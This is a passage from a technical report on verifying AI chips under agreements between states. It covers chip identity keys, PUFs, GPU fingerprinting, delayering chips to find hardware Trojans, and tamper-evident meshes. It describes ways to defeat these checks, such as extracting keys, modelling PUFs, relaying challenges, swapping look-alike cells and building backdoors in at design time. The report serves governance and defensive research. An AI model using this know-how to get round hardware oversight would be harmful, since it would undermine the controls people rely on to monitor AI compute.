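4. The Verifier checks the certificate with the manufacturer's public key, then checks the signature with the chip's public key.
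5. The Verifier looks up the serial number in the registry and confirms that nobody has reported the key stolen or the chip destroyed.

The random number prevents a Prover from recording one answer and reusing it. A correct answer shows that some device with the private key has just responded, but that device may not be the one being tested, because a server could pass the challenge to a chip in another building. An inspector can rule this out by disconnecting the chip from every network and connecting it to the Verifier's own equipment, but a remote Verifier has to rely on response times.

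If a Prover extracts the key, every copy of it gives perfect answers. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design the security system that holds these keys to resist advanced attackers with physical access, and concludes that such attackers could potentially extract the keys with laboratory equipment. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024), a paper on hardware that protects computations from its owner, raises the same concern about keys in fuses, which an attacker may be able to read by imaging the chip.

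The Verifier could make it harder for one device to answer for many by challenging a whole data centre at once with a task that only a large number of chips could finish in time. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* suggests this approach for checking that chips are in the same place. Such a challenge would not expose an altered chip that still computes at full speed and holds a valid key.

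### Generating a key from manufacturing variations

A PUF lets the chip regenerate its key when needed, so there is no stored key to find when the power is off. *Quantum Computer Fingerprinting using Error Syndromes* (2025) traces the idea to a 2002 proposal that used the scattering of light in disordered materials. Researchers later found suitable variations in ordinary silicon.

One common type uses static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside a processor. Each memory cell has two halves designed to be identical. Tiny differences between them make most cells tend to start as either 0 or 1 when the power comes on, so the start-up pattern is characteristic of the chip. Another type, the ring oscillator, sends a signal around a small loop of circuits. Two loops with the same design run at slightly different speeds, and the chip produces a 0 or a 1 depending on which is faster.

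The start-up pattern changes a little each time, whereas a cryptographic key must be exactly right. A typical design for producing a stable key works like this:

1. During enrolment, the manufacturer powers up the chip several times and discards cells that often change.
2. The chip chooses a random secret and encodes it with some redundancy, so that it can later correct errors.
3. It combines the encoded secret with the PUF response and stores the result, known as helper data, in ordinary memory.
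4. It derives a pair of keys from the secret and exports the public key, which the manufacturer certifies. The secret and the PUF response stay inside the chip.
5. At a later start-up, the chip reads the PUF again and combines the new response with the helper data. This gives a slightly damaged copy of the encoded secret, which the chip corrects to recover the original key.

Suppose three cells read 101 at enrolment, and the chip uses them to protect a secret bit, 1, which it encodes as 111. The two patterns differ only in the middle position, so the helper data are 010. Later, on a hotter day, the cells read 100. The chip flips the middle position, as the helper data indicate, and gets 110. A majority vote then restores the secret bit, 1. Someone who reads the helper data learns only which cells agreed with each other, which doesn't reveal the secret if the cells are unbiased.

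Three cells per bit would not be enough. If each cell has a 10% chance of flipping, the vote gives the wrong bit 2.8% of the time, and the chip would almost never recover a 256-bit key correctly. With fifteen cells per bit, the chip would fail to recover the key just under 1% of the time, but the key would need 3,840 cells. Engineers use more efficient codes, but noisier cells always require more redundancy.

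### Measuring uniqueness and reliability

Researchers usually compare PUF responses by their fractional Hamming distance, the share of bits that differ between two responses. Uniqueness is the average distance between different chips' responses to the same challenge, ideally 50%. At 0%, all the chips would give the same response, and near 100%, one chip's response would reveal another's. Reliability is the average distance between repeated readings of the same chip, ideally 0%.

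| Reading | Response |
|---|---|
| Chip A, at enrolment | 1011 0010 1101 0001 |
| Chip A, later and hotter | 1011 0010 1001 0001 |
| Chip B, at enrolment | 0010 1110 0111 1011 |

The two readings of chip A differ in one of 16 positions, a distance of 6.25%. Chips A and B differ in eight, a distance of 50%. A Verifier might accept any response that differs from the record in at most a quarter of its positions. With 16 bits, about 4% of other chips would pass this test by chance. With 256 bits, fewer than one in ten billion would pass. A genuine chip whose bits each flip 10% of the time would be about as unlikely to fail.

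These figures assume that every bit is independent. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) warns that biased bits, unstable bits and correlations between neighbouring bits can leave a PUF with less effective randomness than its length suggests. If the 256 bits were only as random as 64 independent bits, about one chip in 26,000 would pass for any given chip. In a registry of 10 million chips, nearly 400 others would then pass for each chip.

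### Tests of silicon and memory PUFs

*Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) surveys 37 PUF designs that need only software and components already in the device. These designs are the most relevant to AI chips already in use, because the circuits of those chips can't be changed. In designs based on the start-up values of SRAM, readings from different devices differed by about 43% to 51% on average, while readings from the same device differed by 0 to just under 10%. That is easily good enough to tell a few chips apart and, with error correction, to generate a key.

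One design in the survey uses a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of processor from which most AI chips descend. Software runs the GPU faster than its rated speed while it multiplies matrices, and the pattern of errors becomes the response. The distance was 55.6% between devices and 9.9% between readings of the same device. To use this method, a Verifier would need control of the chip's clock, and owners may not want anyone to run expensive hardware above its rated speed. SRAM designs have a different drawback, since software can read the start-up values only just after the power comes on.

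Some designs briefly stop refreshing the device's main memory and record which cells lose their contents. Few cells do, which makes Hamming distance misleading. If ten cells out of 1,000 change in each of two devices, with none in common, the distance is only 2%. Researchers therefore use Jaccard similarity, the number of changed cells that two readings share divided by the number that changed in either. Several of the designs that Li and Merchant compare had similarities of at least 35% between readings of the same device and no more than about 4% between devices. The gap is wide, but readings of the same device vary so much that a key would need strong error correction.

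Li and Merchant caution that the studies used different conditions, so their numbers are not a controlled comparison. They also note that PUFs are difficult to evaluate fairly across large populations of devices. A registry of millions of chips would require such an evaluation.

Changes in temperature and voltage can flip some of a PUF's bits, and the designer has to allow for this noise. Ageing is harder to allow for because its effects last. Years of heat and current change the transistors, and a cell that was almost evenly balanced may start to favour the opposite value. The comparison by Li and Merchant covers uniqueness, reliability and access while the device is running, but not ageing. Short tests on small devices cannot show how a PUF would perform in an AI chip that draws hundreds of watts for several years. Inspectors could compensate for ageing by updating the reference reading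 at each visit, but they would have to confirm the chip's identity first, or they might enrol a substitute.

### Cloning and modelling

"Unclonable" means that a manufacturer can't deliberately make a second chip with the same variations. An attacker may not need a second chip, because a program that predicts the original's responses would fool a remote Verifier just as well.

How easily an attacker can build such a model depends on the type of PUF. Researchers call a PUF "strong" if it accepts a very large number of different challenges, so that the Verifier can use a new one each time. An attacker who observes enough challenges and responses can train a model to predict the rest. The name is therefore misleading, and Bellemare reports that machine-learning attacks have defeated many strong PUF designs and that nobody has yet shown them to be secure. A "weak" PUF gives only a few responses,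 which normally stay inside the chip and are used to generate a key, so an attacker has little data for training a model. Companies already use weak PUFs widely in small connected devices.

Weak PUFs have also failed to resist some attacks. At a 2025 industry conference, Bertrand Cambou of High Entropy Security said that attackers can sometimes replicate or approximate widely used types, including SRAM designs, by measuring them closely. According to SEMI's summary, he proposes measuring a device repeatedly and using AI to check that the readings drift as a real chip's would. The company works on fingerprinting, so it has an interest in pointing out the weaknesses of the alternatives, but the claim fits the basic problem that anyone who learns a fixed pattern can reproduce it.

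After a successful clone, the Verifier can no longer trust the identity of that one chip, or of any chip in the product line if the weakness makes them all predictable. Designers can limit the damage by keeping raw responses inside the chip, restricting the number of queries and using the PUF only to generate a signing key. Bellemare expects that probing most PUFs would destroy the variations they depend on, but thinks their security limits need further research.

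### Telling identical processors apart

Processors also vary in ways that software can measure without a dedicated PUF. The best-known experiment on graphics processors, *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022), comes from research on online privacy. It tested whether a website could tell apart computers with the same hardware and software. A web page gave a slow calculation to one of the GPU's cores and quick ones to the others, so the total time depended mainly on that core. Repeating this for different cores and combinations of cores produced a pattern of timings.

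The researchers tested 88 devices of nine types in the laboratory. Among ten computers with Nvidia GTX 1650 graphics cards, a classifier trained on earlier measurements identified the right machine 95.8% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Accuracy was 93% for ten older Intel machines but only 64% for 23 machines of the next generation, even with the best method. To confirm that the pattern came from the processor, the researchers swapped the processors of two computers and left everything else in place. The classifier then identified each computer as the one its processor had come from.

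The same study found that the pattern was fragile. Accuracy dropped to 50.3% after the ten older Intel machines restarted. Some machines kept their pattern, while others changed it at every restart. A browser update reduced accuracy from about 90% to about 60%, although training on several browser versions restored it. Temperatures between 26.4 and 37 °C made no difference, but a busy AI chip gets much hotter. The study did not test the effect of voltage changes.

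Accuracy also fell as the number of devices grew. Laor and colleagues collected measurements from 2,550 volunteers' devices over seven months. In the test closest to real use, they had ten sets of measurements for each of roughly 2,000 devices, and the first guess identified the correct device 9.2% of the time, compared with the 0.05% expected by chance. This is accurate enough to help an advertiser who can combine it with other clues, but far too inaccurate to be the only proof of a chip's identity.

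Tee and Happel tested a faster method on 24 of Nvidia's H200s, a data-centre AI chip that followed the H100. Their program makes the chip's cores race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed depends on small physical differences. The Verifier supplies a number, the seed, that determines which threads take part and how long each one waits. Different seeds give different fingerprints, so a Prover cannot answer a new seed by replaying an old fingerprint.

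The researchers ran the program ten times on each chip for each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. Each run took 2.9 seconds. They used eight of each ten runs as the record and tried to match the other two to it. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%. They have not yet tested whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and a wide range of temperatures.

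The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that fingerprints are unique among millions of chips. The program only had to find the closest of 24 records. A real Verifier would have to reject an unregistered chip, or a different chip that the Prover had chosen because it resembled the right one. Twenty-four chips make 276 pairs, and even if every pair were clearly distinct, this would only show that fewer than about 1% of pairs are look-alikes. A Prover with 100,000 chips might therefore have up to 1,000 that could pass for any given one. More seeds and more runs would probably reduce this number, but testing that would take thousands of chips.

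Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, measured how long each core of a data-centre GPU takes to fetch data from a shared memory cache. Physical distance across the chip affects the delay, which ranged from 222 to 339 clock cycles. Two L40s had average delays only 0.28 cycles apart, but their patterns across the 142 cores differed enough (a correlation of 0.63) for a classifier to tell them apart every time. After an hour at full load, the delays had shifted by less than 0.4 cycles.

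In a longer test, Alpay and Alpay (2026), *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, ran an RTX 5090, a consumer card, at full load for six hours. The pattern hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.9997 between the first measurement and each later one. The method also distinguished this card from an RTX PRO 6000 every time, but the two are different products with different numbers of cores. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that this does not show the method can distinguish two chips of the same model.

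Some measurements can identify only the model. The same paper found that the delays in an H200 and a B200, one of Nvidia's later data-centre chips, show how each chip divides its memory system. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small rounding differences in arithmetic, which are the same for every GPU of a given model. Either method could detect a cheaper model sold under a false name, but not the swap of one H200 for another. Similar work on ordinary processors, such as *CPU-Auth* (2026), derives a fingerprint from how a processor adjusts its voltage and speed.

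### From consumer devices to data centres

The consumer experiments show that GPUs of the same model differ measurably and that at least some of the difference comes from the processor. This should also be true of data-centre chips, and the H200 and L40 results support it. The accuracy figures can't be applied to data-centre chips, because a browser gives only limited access to the GPU and its timers, whereas a Verifier could run code directly on the chip, which should make the measurements more precise. Data-centre chips also differ among themselves. Alpay and Başaran cite earlier work on the A100 and H100 in which the average delay was roughly the same for every core, so a method for those chips would have to measure particular combinations of core and cache section.

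The volunteers in the privacy study were not trying to fool anyone, but a Prover might, and can change the results because it controls the computer that runs the test. The fingerprint must therefore be hard to calculate without the chip, which Tee and Happel list among the requirements they have yet to establish. They also worry that a Prover could run the program faster than expected and use the time saved to send the challenge to a distant chip. Saving 1% of a 2.9-second run would free 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel through optical fibre to a chip about 2,900 kilometres away and back. The owner could also refuse to run the test, so Alpay and Alpay accept that their method is not tamper-proof.

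An inspector on site with a trusted computer could avoid many of these problems. The fingerprint would then be a useful second check on the cryptographic key, because a Prover who had copied the key would also have to imitate the chip's behaviour. Registration would be quick if checks were infrequent. At eight runs per seed, registering enough seeds for monthly checks over five years would take about 23 minutes per chip in the factory. Registering enough for daily checks would take nearly 12 hours.

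### Features that an identifier does not cover

A genuine chip keeps its identity after someone disables its usage log or removes the limit on its links to other chips, because the private key occupies a tiny part of the die and changes elsewhere need not affect it. A valid signature shows which chip responded, and a signed measurement of the firmware adds evidence about the software, but neither is evidence that the other circuits are intact.

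How much of a chip a PUF protects against tampering depends on what the PUF measures. Tamper evidence is among the standard properties of PUFs, which can give a false impression of how much they protect. In the definition that Bellemare uses, altering the physical object that contains a PUF should, with high probability, change at least one of the PUF's responses. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* says that SRAM PUFs give the rest of the chip no protection against tampering, and distinguishes them from enclosures that are themselves PUFs.

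Measurements across all of a processor's cores cover more of the die, but none of the GPU studies altered a chip to see whether its fingerprint changed. Tolerating normal variation in a fingerprint also makes tampering harder to detect. A Verifier who accepts differences in up to a quarter of the bits, to allow for heat and ageing, will also accept an alteration that changes a tenth of them.

### When the issuer of keys is not trusted

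Trusting a certificate requires trusting the party that signed it. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) describes how a chip could receive its identity when it first starts up. The chip combines the responses of several PUFs, converts the result into a 256-bit identifier and sends it over an encrypted connection to a central system, which registers it. This works if the factory and the operator of the central system are honest, but in an agreement between rival states, the factory may be in one of those states or under its influence.

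A dishonest issuer could keep a copy of each private key when loading it into a chip. Generating the key inside the chip from a PUF would prevent this, because the manufacturer cannot choose or predict the physical variations that determine the key. But the issuer could still sign a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist. An ordinary computer could then hold the matching private key and answer every challenge correctly, and the Verifier could not tell from the signatures that there was no chip.

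One defence is for monitors to independently count the chips that leave the factory and compare the total with the number of certificates. Another is to require more than one party to sign each certificate, so that no single party can certify a chip that doesn't exist. The Verifier could also record behavioural fingerprints itself before the chips are sold, so that it need not rely on the manufacturer's key. But anyone who obtained these records would know the expected answers, whereas a list of public keys is harmless if it leaks. Two rival states could each register every chip with their own secret seeds, so that neither had to trust the other's records.

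None of these measures would help if the manufacturer had sabotaged the circuit that generates the key. A circuit that looks like a PUF from outside could produce values that its designer already knows, or a hidden function could release the private key on command. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the concern that a party could build in a backdoor for extracting keys. Such a chip would pass every identity test, so finding the backdoor would require examining the circuit itself.

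## Experiments on checking a chip's circuits against its design

Engineers describe a chip's circuit in code, and software turns the code into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them. Other software turns the netlist into a layout, a file with the shape and position of every structure on every layer, and the factory builds the chip from that file. To show that a chip has the required circuits and no others, an examiner would have to confirm that the silicon matches the layout and that the layout matches the netlist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes this check and notes that the semiconductor industry already takes chips apart to investigate failures and gather evidence for intellectual property lawsuits.

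### How an examiner takes a chip apart

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on reverse engineering hardware. They describe five stages in getting from a packaged chip to its netlist:

1. The examiner removes the package and then delayers the die, taking off one layer at a time. The surface has to stay flat, and the examiner has to stop before damaging the layer below. Examiners often cut through a spare specimen first to learn how thick each layer is.
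2. A scanning electron microscope photographs each exposed layer as a grid of small, overlapping tiles.
3. Software joins the tiles into one picture per layer and lines up the layers.
4. Software labels the transistors, the wires and the vias, which are the vertical connections between layers.
5. Software works out which gates are present and how they are connected, a step known as circuit extraction.

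An examiner who trusts the layout file can skip the last stage and compare the pictures with the file. Without a trusted layout, the examiner needs the netlist, and labelling errors matter more because a speck mistaken for a break in a wire changes the extracted circuit. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) still describes accurate labelling as a challenge because the images are noisy and uneven in quality and the structures are complex.

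The equipment costs millions of dollars. Karadağ and colleagues find that the gap between the chips academics study and the newest generations is widening. They also tried to reproduce the main results of the 30 papers that had published their data or tools, and succeeded with seven. Government and commercial laboratories may be well ahead of the published work, but a Verifier could not rely on that without seeing their results.

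### A controlled test on four chips

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested whether pictures of a chip would reveal small changes to its standard cells. These are ready-made groups of transistors that each carry out a simple logical operation and together make up most of a chip's logic. The researchers used four chips that Moos had designed, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre generations. These numbers once gave the size of the smallest features, and a lower number still means denser circuits.

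Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers altered the layout files because nobody could add a Trojan to the finished chips. A "red team" made ten changes to each file at random positions. A "blue team", which did not know what had changed or where, removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer, which holds the cells. Where the file showed only filler, the blue team's software looked for vias, which would indicate a working cell. Elsewhere, it compared each cell with a reference picture of the same cell type.

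| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Time to take the pictures | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
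| Time to compare them | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, a rate of about 0.015%. A person could look through 517 pictures in a few hours. Dirt caused 161 of the false alarms, and Ruhr University Bochum reports that a single hair could hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Cleaner rooms and microscopes built for imaging chips should therefore improve the results.

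All three missed changes were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, the densest of the four. With only six replacements on that chip, the true detection rate could be from about 12% to 88%. The test also covered only the lowest layer, so it would not have revealed a change to the wiring above. The red team chose its changes at random, whereas a real attacker would choose the ones hardest to see.

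### Cells that look alike

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the same images to find out whether the misses came from poor image quality or from the cells themselves. They combined 50 examples of each type of cell to filter out noise and recorded where the vias were. They then scored every pair of types that had the same width but different functions, from 0 if no vias coincided to 1 if all did.

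The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older generations and 0.5 in the 28-nanometre one. Five pairs scored 1 at 28 nanometres, one at 90 and one at 40. The highest score at 65 nanometres was 0.97. In most of the closest pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs, so swapping them reverses a logical decision without changing any wiring.

When used as a detector, the new method found all 40 of the original changes. It raised fewer false alarms than the earlier software on every chip except the 65-nanometre one, where it misidentified bright spots in the images as vias. But it missed most of the swaps that Dorschel and colleagues simulated within the pairs that scored 1. A detection rate measured on random changes is therefore weak evidence of how well a method would detect changes made by an attacker who knows which cells look alike.

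To show what such an attacker could achieve, the researchers designed, but did not manufacture, a small processor in which a few of these swaps disabled the check on what software may do. Ordinary programs on a chip with this flaw could read secret keys and get around secure boot.

The remedy adds little overhead if the designer applies it in advance. Leaving nine types of cell out of the 28-nanometre design increased its area by 0.013%, its power use by 0.022% and its signal delays by 0.047%. An attacker could still insert one of the banned types, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. A rule on AI chips could require new designs to leave out such cells, but it would not protect chips already in use.

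Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink. They base this on a single 28-nanometre cell library, and cite a study of a 55-nanometre library that found no identical patterns. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for the process generations used in AI chips.

### Scaling up to an AI chip

*X-ray world record*, a news release from the Swiss university EPFL, says advanced chips have more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, the 80 billion transistors of an H100 would occupy about 800 square millimetres. One microscope working at the speed of the 28-nanometre test would need about 3.4 years to photograph one layer of a die that size. If false alarms were as frequent per square millimetre as in that test, there would be around 300,000 of them.

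These estimates are probably too low for the equipment that Puschner and colleagues used, because an AI chip has smaller features and halving the width of each pixel quadruples the number of pixels. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also cites up to 100 layers for modern chips. Better equipment would reduce the time greatly, but full examination would still be slow even for ordinary parts. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) say that forensic methods take days to weeks per device, in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*.

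*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests scanning only the parts that matter, such as a known security module. If the module occupied 1 mm², photographing its lowest layer would take about 37 hours at the speed of the 28-nanometre test. An AI chip's smaller features would take longer to photograph with the same equipment, and the layers above would add more time. The examiner would also have to trace the wires out of the module to check that it isn't a decoy. Such a scan could show that the required security circuits are present, but not that the rest of the die is free of circuits that bypass them.

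The same paper proposes dividing the work among several copies of the chip. For a chip with 100 layers, examiners would take 100 copies, strip each down to a different layer and photograph them all at once. They could also use several copies for the same layer to average out noise, or scan with many electron beams in parallel. Machines that make the stencils for chip production already use about 260,000 beams. These methods cost more and destroy more chips.

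Splitting the layers among several specimens works well for detecting a Trojan that the designer or factory put into every chip, but badly if only some chips have it. If one chip in ten has an altered layer, examiners who photograph that layer on a single specimen have only a 10% chance of seeing the alteration, even with perfect pictures.

### X-rays and infrared light

A method that left the chip working would let inspectors examine far more chips. X-rays pass through silicon and metal and have produced the sharpest pictures of a chip's interior without delayering. Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland reached a resolution of 4 nanometres, according to EPFL, by moving a sample through an X-ray beam in tiny steps and calculating the image from the way the X-rays scattered. They had to cut the sample, which was less than 5 micrometres wide, out of the chip. They also needed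 a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. Physics Today (2024) reports that the image took 40 hours of measurement, which an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory reduce to one hour.

Chips do not always have to be cut for imaging. In the experiment reported in *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023), X-rays sent through a 16-nanometre chip at an angle produced an image with points 27 nanometres apart, but the angle left some ambiguity about which layer a feature belonged to. Members of the Swiss team also say that X-rays can image intact dies. However, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues concede in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that such methods are too slow for large-scale inspection of microchips.

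Few inspectorates could use a synchrotron routinely. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory instrument at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that fits inside a modified electron microscope. It resolved details of 75 to 80 nanometres in a 130-nanometre chip, and a new detector cut the measurement time from about 240 hours to just over 10. The researchers estimate that two hours would have been enough for a similar image. But they first had to grind the chip down to its last six circuit layers, so it could not have gone back into service. They think industry still has no great option for fast, in-house, non-destructive imaging at resolutions below 500 nanometres.

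Infrared imaging is much quicker and cheaper. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a camera can photograph the circuits through the back of the die. Huang (2023) did this with a lightly modified digital camera. *Andrew "bunnie" Huang's IRIS Robot Peers Behind Silicon Chips*, an article on the technology site Hackster, describes a later automated version that photographs a whole chip in minutes at a resolution of around a micrometre. The method requires a package that leaves the back of the silicon exposed. The back of the die usually faces the cooler in large processors, so an inspector might get a clear view by removing the cooler.

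*On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), a post on Huang's blog, bunnie studios, presents infrared pictures of a 22-nanometre chip that were sharp enough to count its blocks of memory but not to distinguish individual gates. Such pictures can still put an upper limit on how much extra circuitry the chip could contain. Without inspection, a designer could hide several kilobytes of memory that software would never find. Huang estimates that inspection would reduce this to a few dozen bytes at most, which an attacker could hide only by customising the memory at the factory. Huang would use the camera to rule out large additions and the chip's own self-tests to check the small-scale structure.

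Infrared methods that produce sharper images are slower. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) estimated that scanning a chip-sized area with a focused infrared spot would take several hours to tens of days.

The table compares the main methods. The last column scales each result up to 1 mm², the assumed size of the security module, and assumes one machine running continuously.

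| Method | Resolution | Sample | Condition of the chip | Time for 1 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope | Fine enough to show vias at 28 nm | 0.96 mm² of one layer | Destroyed | 37 hours for one layer |
| Synchrotron X-rays | 4 nm | Less than 5 µm wide | Sample cut out | About 230 years, or 6 after the upgrade |
| Laboratory X-rays | 75–80 nm | About 1,200 µm³ | Ground down to six layers | About 3 years, or 8 months with shorter exposures |
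| Infrared camera | About 1 µm | Whole chip | Intact | Minutes |

Unlike the electron microscope, the X-ray methods record several layers at once, but they are still far too slow to check a security module, let alone a whole AI chip. Infrared imaging is fast enough to use on every sampled chip, but it would not show the changes that Dorschel and colleagues made.

### Power and electromagnetic signatures

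Examiners can also detect a circuit from the power it draws and the electromagnetic waves it emits. They run a standard task, record these signals and compare them with those expected from a sound chip. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) explains that an active Trojan changes power use markedly, while a dormant one leaves only a subtle trace. The manufacturing variations that help identify a chip can hide that trace.

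The size of the chip is also a problem. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) gives a rule of thumb that such methods miss Trojans more than three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the whole design. On an H100, a Trojan of fewer than about 8 million transistors might go undetected, and possibly one of up to 80 million. The rule is old, and an examiner could improve the chance of detection by exercising one part of the chip at a time. But the backdoor that Dorschel and colleagues designed was far smaller than this, since it replaced only a few cells and added none.

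Recent experiments have used much smaller circuits. Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, tested encryption circuits with four different Trojans. Their method clearly separated the signals of activated Trojans from normal signals without using a trusted chip for comparison. However, an inspector may not know how to activate a Trojan, and its designer would probably choose a trigger that occurs very rarely. Other researchers have detected dormant Trojans by reflecting radio waves off a circuit. After training on one specimen, their method recognised the Trojans in nine others with no false alarms.

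Thummala and colleagues trained a program on the power use of known-good microcontrollers (small, simple processors) to flag any device that behaved differently. They propose the method as a middle tier between basic functional tests and forensic examination. It could serve as the first test in a two-stage inspection of AI chips, but its sensitivity on them is unknown.

### When the designer is the suspect

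Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original layout was free of backdoors and that the danger lay in manufacturing and transport. That is reasonable for a company that sends its own design to an outside factory. In an agreement between rival states, however, the Prover may control the company that supplied the layout. In that case, a perfect match would show only that the factory followed the layout, which could itself contain a backdoor.

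Using a trusted specimen instead of a file doesn't solve the problem, because the specimen comes from the same designer. Comparing chips with each other would reveal a Trojan that is in only some of the chips in a production run, but not one that is in all of them.

The Verifier therefore has to start from something it can judge for itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* takes this to be the design code. Experts would examine the code for backdoors and then confirm that the silicon implements it. They could extract the circuit from images of the chip and check it against the code, or run the design software again on the approved code and compare the resulting layout with the chip. However, the software may not produce the same layout twice, and running it for a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Rerunning it for a separate security module would take much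 less computing power, and the Verifier could ask the designer to record every setting so that the result is repeatable.

Examining the code is a separate task. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists methods that include standard test cases, attacks by specialists and formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design has a stated property. The paper rates them all as challenging, and formal verification works best on designs with a narrow purpose. This is another reason to put the required features in a small module. Open-source security modules already exist, and rival states could examine the same one before asking chipmakers to adopt it.

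Overseeing manufacturing would reduce the need to take chips apart. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists it as an alternative or a supplement to delayering but gives little detail. Dorschel and colleagues recommend protecting the layout file with digital signatures, restricting access to it and logging every change. Monitors at the factory could use the same controls to confirm that the file used in production is the one the Verifier approved. This monitoring would still depend on the earlier examination of the design, and it would not cover chips made before the monitors arrived.

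An untrusted designer also creates a problem for attestation, because the reference value for the approved firmware normally comes from the designer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the Verifier and the Prover jointly emulate a compliant start-up inside a protected environment that keeps the Prover's code private, then use the resulting fingerprint as the reference value. Both sides would need to trust the protected environment's hardware, and the emulation would have to reproduce the real chip's start-up exactly.

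The designer might even misstate the chip's speed, which would matter for a rule that limits computation. The Verifier could estimate the speed by testing the chip against known models. To determine it precisely, the Verifier would have to work out from the scanned circuits how many operations the chip can perform in each clock cycle.

### What pictures cannot settle

Some changes do not alter a chip's visible layout. Transistors depend on doping, the addition of small amounts of other elements to the silicon. Dorschel and colleagues note that a factory can change the doping to alter a circuit's behaviour without leaving obvious signs in an image. Special electron-microscope techniques can reveal such changes, but obtaining uniformly good pictures of a whole die would be costly and difficult. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* described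 this as extremely hard in practice for large, modern designs, and reported that good pictures of the contact layer, just above the transistors, cost 16 times as much as pictures of a metal layer. Electrical tests might detect an altered circuit that pictures miss, unless the change has no effect until a rare trigger occurs.

Pictures also reveal only a limited amount about firmware. If the factory built the first boot instructions into the layout, an examiner can in principle read them from the silicon. Later firmware is usually stored elsewhere and loaded when the chip starts, and examining one chip in a laboratory gives no evidence of what the others are running. Pictures of the delayered chip can show that the circuits for checking firmware are sound, which would give the Verifier more reason to trust attestations from other chips of the same design.

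Checking a chip against its design cannot reveal flaws in the design itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions a vulnerability in the permanent boot memory of Apple devices, which no software update could repair. Apple's chips matched their design, which contained the flaw. If a similar flaw were found in a security module, the Verifier might have to stop relying on that module and use checks outside the chip.

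Finally, the designer may refuse to hand over the layout or the code because they are among its most valuable secrets. Puschner and colleagues published only reduced versions of their design files, and Karadağ and colleagues say that unresolved legal limits on sharing data hold back the whole field. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that disclosure may harm designers less than it appears to, since thieves have reportedly already taken much of the intellectual property in leading AI chips. It also suggests open-source security modules and ways of checking a design without revealing it. A company would more readily disclose the design of the security module alone, but the Verifier would then have no reference design for the rest of the die.

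## Experiments on detecting tampering after manufacture

Delayering can show that a sampled chip matched its design, but it destroys the chip and cannot detect later tampering with other chips. Engineers can instead surround a chip, board or server with something that tampering would disturb. Heat, vibration and age also disturb it, so every such method has to distinguish a small intrusion from the ordinary changes in a working computer.

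### Conductive meshes and certified modules

The most established protection is a conductive mesh, a pattern of fine wires wrapped around a circuit board. A monitoring circuit inside measures the mesh's electrical resistance. Drilling or cutting through the mesh will probably break a wire, and the circuit then erases the secret keys. Such meshes protect some hardware security modules, the sealed devices where banks and cloud companies keep cryptographic keys.

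In *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues compare two commercial modules. The IBM module has four layers of tracks in a flexible plastic envelope under hard resin. The tracks on the most sensitive layer are at most 0.3 mm apart, and the pattern differs between devices. The HP module has a single loop of wire, with tracks 1 mm wide and 1 mm apart, in two covers that break an electrical connection if someone prises them open.

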